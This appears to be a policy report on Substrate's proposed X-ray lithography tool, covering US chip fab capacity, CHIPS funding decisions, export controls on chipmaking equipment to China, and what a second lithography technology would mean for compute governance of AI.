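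On those rough numbers, which leave out Samsung, Intel's line at full capacity would give the United States between 22 and 31 percent of capacity at this level. That would seem to put the goal of a fifth within reach already, but the US share would fall without more fabs. Borecraft expects TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and A16 to grow by 70 percent a year through 2028, which would reduce the share from Intel's 40,000 wafers to about 13 percent. Intel's line also does little for AI companies as long as it mainly makes Intel's own processors. Meeting the goal in a way that helps them depends largely on how soon TSMC makes 2 nm chips in Arizona.

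Samsung is the third company with an advanced American project, a fab in Taylor, Texas. In July 2025, it agreed to make AI chips for Tesla there under a $16.5 billion contract. TSMC is considering Texas too. It is also discussing a role in Terafab, Tesla and SpaceX's chip factory project, but insists on running any fab that results.

Making chips in the United States costs more, but TSMC can afford it. The company expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Its gross margin was 67.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

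### Why a fab in Arizona still needs ASML

A fab moved to Arizona still needs ASML's EUV machines. Making 30,000 wafers a month at 3 nm, with 20 EUV passes per wafer, would require 7.2 million passes a year, enough to occupy about 12 machines under Patel's assumptions. Those machines would come from the same limited yearly output that supplies fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. The dependence on ASML will last, since Intel already uses High-NA EUV in production and TSMC plans to adopt it in 2030.

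American fabs protect the supply of chips against a war, blockade or earthquake in Taiwan, but a shortage of ASML machines, or an interruption in the parts and service that keep installed machines running, could still disrupt it. Substrate says it can remove this risk with an American tool.

The gap is less dangerous than the dependence on Taiwan, because the Netherlands is an American ally and faces no comparable military threat. ASML also depends on the United States for its light sources and reticle stages. An American tool would be useful mainly because it could add capacity and competition. Substrate also plans to run foundries, but TSMC, Intel and Samsung already have foundry projects in the United States, so the tool is the only part of its plan that nobody else is already building there at scale.

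### How EUV went to a Dutch company

Substrate's supporters see the company as a chance to correct an old mistake. American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV, and some of the people who worked on it at Lawrence Livermore, Lawrence Berkeley and Sandia now work for Substrate or advise it, according to The Edge Singapore. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers formed a consortium, the EUV LLC, to pay the laboratories to develop the technology further. ASML later joined and obtained a licence to the results. In 2001 it bought Silicon Valley Group, an American maker of lithography machines that also held a licence.

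Patel and colleagues argue that the United States thereby let "crown jewel" technology leave the country, and that an American firm should have brought it to market. They add that nobody clearly saw the technology's importance at the time, and that ASML did much of the hard work over the next two decades.

The work needed to bring EUV into production weakens the argument that letting the licence go abroad was a mistake. ASML delivered its first prototype machines in 2006, but chipmakers began volume production with EUV only around 2019. ASML also needed outside funding, and in 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung agreed to put €1.38 billion into its research. Silicon Valley Group was a much smaller company in a market that ASML, Nikon and Canon dominated. It might have done the same with enough money and patience, but keeping the licence in the United States would not have provided either.

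Public laboratories can produce the basis of a new lithography technology, as they did with EUV, which is encouraging for Substrate's science. But turning EUV into a factory machine took far longer than Substrate's schedule allows. IO+ reports that in early 2024 the company was still adjusting its air conditioning to stop vibrations from spoiling its prints.

### Substrate's dealings with Washington

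Officials in the CHIPS research office under Biden thought Substrate's plan too improbable. The Trump administration has been more receptive. Proud has met with Vice President Vance, and the company has been in contact with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. These contacts show political interest, which a company promising to beat foreign rivals can easily attract, but they are little evidence of whether its machine works.

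As of October 2025, Substrate had received no direct federal funding. It had received some public support indirectly, through its use of the national laboratories and its investor In-Q-Tel, which gets most of its budget from the intelligence agencies. Substrate does not appear among the recipients of the CHIPS awards that Commerce announced through July 2026.

By then, Commerce had become less cautious about improbable technology. NIST, the agency that runs the CHIPS programmes, lists up to $75 million for Extropic in *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. Extropic wants to compute with natural thermal fluctuations. The seven preliminary awards total $874 million, and the government will take a minority stake in each company.

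Substrate could still apply for research funding under NIST's *CHIPS Research and Development Office Broad Agency Announcement*, which invites proposals on a rolling basis. It closed in September for a system upgrade and was due to reopen in November. Applicants may have to give the government shares, royalties or licences to their intellectual property. Such licences could be awkward for Substrate, which keeps its methods secret.

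### Why xLight received federal money

The award closest to Substrate's field went to xLight, the startup developing an accelerator that would supply EUV light to ASML's machines. Commerce signed a letter of intent in December 2025. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) records the final award of $150 million in June 2026. The money will help build a prototype in Albany, New York. xLight plans to start using the prototype in 2028, first with current EUV machines and then for research at shorter wavelengths.

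Lutnick defended the investment by telling the same history as Substrate's supporters. "For far too long, America ceded the frontier of advanced lithography to others," he said in NIST's announcement of the letter. But xLight would replace only the light source, which ASML already makes in California, so the United States would still depend on ASML for the rest of the machine.

xLight had not exposed a wafer by October 2025, whereas Substrate had. In that respect the government chose the company with less to show. But xLight has set itself a much smaller task. It needs to deliver one component to an industry that already has working optics, masks, resists and fabs, while Substrate has to make a new exposure tool work and then master every other step of chipmaking.

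The government was to receive $150 million of equity in xLight for its $150 million, which could make it the company's largest shareholder (Bowden, 2025, *Semiconductor Company xLight to Receive $150M in Federal Incentives*). By June 2026, xLight was in talks to raise another $350 million (Dina, 2026, *xLight EUV bet*).

Commerce had asked for proposals to build facilities that use particle accelerators as light sources for chipmaking. On its face, that description also covers Substrate and Inversion Semiconductor, another startup. Inversion says its accelerator-based machine could print denser chips faster than EUV (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*). Because several companies are now pursuing the idea, the government can back accelerator lithography without backing Substrate.

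### Should public money go to a long shot?

Established fabs offer the more certain return. TSMC and Intel already make advanced chips in Arizona, and a grant tied to milestones pays for a known type of factory. But TSMC no longer seems to need much help. It plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, more than the $50 billion that the CHIPS Act provides for factories and research together. Another billion dollars in grants would probably barely change its plans. Intel had a better claim to support, but the 2025 agreement removed the milestones that tied its grant to building new factories.

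A prototype costs far less, and the possible gain is large. A $150 million grant that raised the chance of a second lithography technology succeeding by two percentage points would pay for itself if success were worth at least $7.5 billion to the public. That value is plausible, since ASML's EUV sales were €11.6 billion in 2025 alone. The two-point increase is doubtful, because the grant would add nothing to the chance of success if private investors would have paid for the same work anyway.

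The main expense would come after the prototype, in building a fab. The New York Times, as quoted by osnium, put the cost of an advanced fab at $25 billion. In July 2026 the CHIPS factory fund had about $3.8 billion left to award, or 15 percent of that cost. If the government owned shares in Substrate, it would also find it harder to refuse the company's requests for the rest of the money.

The original CHIPS method of paying in stages suits a company like Substrate better than a large purchase of shares. Commerce could make each payment depend on independent measurements of speed, alignment and yield, which Substrate could provide without publishing how the tool works. A shared laboratory like the cancelled EUV Accelerator could also support new lithography, serving xLight, Inversion and university groups as well as Substrate. Either approach would cost the government little if Substrate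 failed, and would give it better evidence before anyone asked it to help pay for a fab.

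## What would X-ray lithography change for export controls on China and for AI governance?

The United States and its allies keep China from buying the machines that print the most advanced chips. American export law already covers X-ray lithography machines, so Substrate could not freely sell its tool to a Chinese chipmaker. The greater risks to the controls are that someone copies the tool, or that China learns from its success a quicker way to replace ASML's machines.

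### How the controls grew

Controls on advanced lithography began in 2019, when the Dutch government, under pressure from Washington, let the export licence lapse for an EUV machine that SMIC, China's largest foundry, had ordered from ASML. According to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026), ASML has never shipped its most advanced EUV machines to China. Later controls extended to immersion DUV machines, which are less advanced than EUV machines but print finer patterns than dry DUV machines by using a layer of water between the lens and the wafer.

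| Date | Government | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Netherlands | Stops licensing EUV machines for China |
| October 2022 | United States | Requires licences for American tools, and for Americans' work, at China's advanced fabs |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands | Require licences for advanced chipmaking tools, including the better immersion DUV machines |
| October 2023 | United States | Adds more types of tool and reaches some older immersion machines bound for advanced fabs |
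| September 2024 | Netherlands | Takes over the licensing of those older machines |
| December 2024 | United States | Extends its rules to more tools that foreign companies make |
| September 2025 | United States | Extends its blacklist to companies in which listed firms own at least half |
| November 2025 | United States | Suspends the September rule for a year |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues the American rules. Its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, covered both AI chips and chipmaking tools, so that China could not make the chips it was no longer allowed to buy.

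Washington has also used the controls to bargain. The November 2025 suspension was part of a truce in which China paused new limits on its rare-earth exports. A month later, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 AI chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue.

The MATCH Act, a bipartisan congressional bill from April 2026, would tighten the controls on chipmaking tools. It would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing these tools in China. If an ally refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American rules to that ally's equipment. The bill covers more DUV machines than current rules do. Its servicing limits could hurt Chinese fabs soonest, because the fabs need parts and maintenance to keep their existing machines running.

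The MATCH Act puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, or roughly $10 billion (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026), so the bill threatens most of the company's Chinese business. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". In early December, when the bill was still only a proposal, the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", as the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

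### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The United States claims authority over some machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands, on two grounds. The first is that the machines contain American parts. A foreign product falls under US rules if controlled American components exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent, but BIS has set that share at zero for certain chipmaking tools.

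The second ground, the foreign direct product rule, covers foreign goods made with American technology or software. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* extended the rule to more chipmaking tools, including tools that qualify just because they contain a chip from a fab with American equipment. Almost every fab has such equipment, so nearly any modern tool qualifies.

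In practice, Washington has left the Netherlands to license ASML's exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts ASML's foreign-made tools if a company ships them from a listed partner country, such as the Netherlands or Japan, or from a country with equivalent controls. Companies with a Chinese parent don't qualify for the exemption. The MATCH Act would make this arrangement conditional on allies following American policy. Washington also has more direct leverage over ASML because the company depends on American light sources and reticle stages.

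Substrate's tool would raise no such dispute, because US export rules apply to American-made goods wherever they go.

### What the controls have achieved

The controls have kept EUV out of Chinese fabs but have not stopped China from making fairly advanced chips. SMIC makes 7 nm-class chips, including Huawei's AI processors, by multi-patterning on immersion DUV machines. The smallest pitch these machines can print in one exposure is about 71 nm (with 193 nm light, an NA of 1.35 and the minimum k₁ of 0.25). The metal lines on a 7 nm-class chip have a pitch of about 40 nm, so SMIC has to build the finest layers in at least two rounds. Each round takes machine time and adds a chance of misalignment.

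Low yields and small volumes reflect that difficulty. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 percent of Huawei's newest AI chips worked, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and that Huawei planned to make about 400,000 AI chips that year. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make 200,000 at most. Kessler had a reason to present the controls as effective, and yields usually rise as a process matures, so these figures are not a safe guide to Huawei's output in late 2026.

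China has also begun to make its own immersion DUV machines. Potkin reported in July 2026, in *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*, that a state-owned Shanghai company, Aishengna, was leading production, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. SMIC was to be among the first customers. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. Potkin's source said the Chinese machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's. China is stronger in etching and deposition tools than in lithography, which helps with multi-patterning.

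China's own EUV machines are further off. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory that former engineers of Western companies had helped build by reverse engineering. The machine was completed in early 2025 and fills nearly a whole factory floor. It had produced EUV light but no working chips. According to Asia Times, the government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* names precision optics, of the kind Zeiss makes for ASML, as a major remaining obstacle.

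News from October 2026 fits that timetable. Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts it three to five years from mass production. ASML's sources produce about 500 watts. Even if the rest of a Chinese machine matched ASML's, a 15-watt source would limit it to a few wafers an hour.

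ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says the MATCH Act would speed up Chinese development of competing tools. Dassen is not neutral, since ASML would lose sales under the bill, but the fact that thousands of engineers work on China's EUV project suggests that the controls have given China a strong motive to build its own machines. Defenders of the controls can reply that China was funding lithography research long before 2019 and would have wanted its own machines anyway.

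Both readings can be true, because a country can try harder and still remain years behind. If China makes chips with its own EUV machines in 2030, it will do so about 11 years after chipmakers elsewhere began volume production with EUV. SMIC would have needed some of those years to master a machine from ASML, but being denied one has probably delayed it by most of a decade.

The argument over DUV is more evenly balanced. Chinese suppliers can't yet replace ASML's machines, so ending servicing would quickly cut Chinese output. But it would also give every Chinese fab more reason to buy local machines and help fix their faults than it has while it can still buy from ASML.

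### Would an X-ray tool need an export licence?

The US control list already names X-ray lithography. Entry 3B001 covers chipmaking equipment, and BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) expanded the tools it controls. Paragraph f.1 of the entry, in eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* as in force in August 2026, covers machines that expose a wafer step by step "using photo-optical or X-ray methods". It applies to any such machine whose light has a wavelength below 193 nm, regardless of resolution or overlay. A DUV machine at 193 nm or longer is covered only if it also meets resolution and overlay criteria, including a maximum overlay of 1.50 nm. Substrate's reported overlay of up to 1.6 nm might therefore exempt a DUV machine from the paragraph, but it doesn't affect whether an X-ray machine is covered.

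The licence requirement applies to Macau and to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Substrate would not need a licence under this paragraph to ship a tool to Taiwan or South Korea.

The wording may leave a gap, because paragraph f.1 covers only machines that step across the wafer. An X-ray machine that worked differently might fall under entry 3B991, whose anti-terrorism control does not by itself require a licence for China. The gap is probably small, since a machine for 300 mm wafers would almost certainly have to step, and BIS separately restricts what American companies may send to China's advanced fabs.

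Whether the EUV controls would cover supplies for Substrate's machines depends on the wavelength, which Substrate has not disclosed. The list controls several products for EUV, such as the thin films that keep dust off masks, and American rules define EUV as light between 5 and 124 nm. Products for 6.5 nm light would therefore count as EUV products even if Substrate called the light X-rays. Products for light below 5 nm would not, and the list places blank X-ray masks in the weaker entry, 3B991.

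Technical data can be as valuable as the machine. Sending China the software or know-how to develop or produce the tool would need a licence under entries 3D992 and 3E992. Other entries cover software and know-how that raise the hourly output of a machine in paragraph f.1 by more than 1 percent, which would be the goal of much of Substrate's future engineering.

The rules are looser for foreign staff inside the United States. Showing controlled data to a foreign employee normally counts as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. But the national security rule for the tool's data exempts deemed exports. Under that rule alone, a Chinese citizen employed by Substrate in San Francisco could study the designs without a licence. The data also fall under a separate regional stability requirement, which has its own terms.

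BIS is stricter about process data for gate-all-around transistors, the type used in 2 nm chips. Employees from China generally need a licence to see this data, with exceptions for some existing staff. The national security rules would therefore protect Substrate's transistor recipes more than the lithography tool that is supposed to set the company apart.

### Why chip production matters for governing AI

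Compute governance means controlling or monitoring chips to steer who can build powerful AI, and how. Sastry, Heim and colleagues set out the case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold. Training a leading model takes so many chips that the data centre is hard to hide. Few companies can make the chips or the tools used to produce them, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few firms. It could then see who is building large systems, direct compute towards some uses, or cut off those who break the rules. Sastry and colleagues also warn that such powers could threaten privacy and concentrate control.

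Inspectors could check a country's chip count against its lithography machines, which limit how many chips it can make. Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of AI chips a year takes about 3.5 EUV machines, so a country with seven could make at most about two gigawatts a year with EUV. Inspectors could work this out without visiting a data centre. The method misses imported chips, old stock and chips made with DUV machines. It works best for EUV because ASML ships so few machines and installs each one itself.

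Proposals for international agreements rely on the same facts. In 2025 Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and monitors chip production. A second lithography technology would complicate such an agreement, though how much can only be inferred and depends on who ends up with the tool.

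### If the tool stays in one American foundry

The US government could deny chips from Substrate's fabs to anyone without asking the Dutch or Japanese governments. It already has rules for this that require foundries to presume an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved designer vouches for its performance or the packaging company confirms that it has too few transistors to be one. Substrate could also turn customers away itself.

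A working American X-ray lithography tool would not change what ASML can sell to China, so Washington would still need Dutch cooperation to restrict those sales. But it might press harder for that cooperation, because the American tool would limit the damage if the Netherlands responded by delaying EUV shipments.

American officials could easily count Substrate's chips by requiring reports from a single company. Foreign governments would have a harder time because Substrate is private and plans to sell no machines, whereas ASML publishes its sales, which lets outsiders estimate how many EUV machines exist. A fab-sized accelerator would be hard to hide, but outsiders could infer little about output from even an exact count of tools while the tools' speed remained secret.

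China would probably not accept a treaty that opened its own fabs to inspectors but exempted Substrate's. Substrate could allow inspections and still keep its lithography tool secret, because inspectors could count the finished wafers as they leave the building.

### If someone copies or sells the method

Patel and colleagues expect Substrate's technology to attract imitators and spies, as EUV has. Substrate gets some protection from running the tool only in its own fabs, because a rival can't buy a used machine and take it apart. This helps less against departing staff. The Shenzhen project relied on former employees of Western companies, and at a firm of about 50 people each engineer may know a large part of the design.

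A theft of the technology would leave Washington and The Hague with much less power to deny chips. They could still withhold other things a copied tool needed, such as photoresists, measuring instruments and some accelerator parts. China would have leverage too, since the strong magnets in this kind of light source often contain rare-earth metals, and China refines most of the world's supply. Foreign governments would have no sales records, so they would have to estimate the number of copied tools from buildings, power use and purchases of parts.

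Legal sales to allies would be easier to manage, because Substrate would know its customers and resale to China would need an American licence. But with two suppliers, the chokepoint would work only if the Netherlands and the United States refused the same buyers, and each country would have a company that lost money as a result.

### If China gets there on its own

Patel and colleagues say several Chinese teams are working on X-ray lithography as well as EUV, and that some plan to use particle accelerators. If one succeeded, Beijing could supply its own AI companies and decide which other countries received the chips or the machines. Washington could still restrict other tools and materials but could no longer rely on restricting lithography. Without an agreement, only Beijing would know exactly how many of these chips existed.

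X-ray lithography would not necessarily be easier for China than EUV. An accelerator could replace the tin-droplet light source, but China's main difficulty is optics, and X-rays are even harder to reflect than EUV light. Older X-ray systems needed no mirrors to project the pattern, but their full-size masks were a serious problem.

Even if Substrate kept all its secrets, its success could help China, because a research programme is easier to fund once someone has proved that the approach works. Western governments have taken confidence from the belief that rivals need a very long time to match ASML. In April 2025 ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV. Substrate's supporters argue that a small company can do something comparable within a few years and at a fraction of the cost. If they are right, a state with far more money and engineers might do it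 too.

The samples so far only partly support that worry. They suggest that a small team can print fine features quickly, but Substrate had help from national laboratories and EUV veterans. Most of EUV's delay also came after the first prototypes. If Substrate reached volume production around 2029, that would be much stronger evidence, and governments that expect lithography to hold back Chinese AI well into the 2030s would have reason to shorten their estimates.
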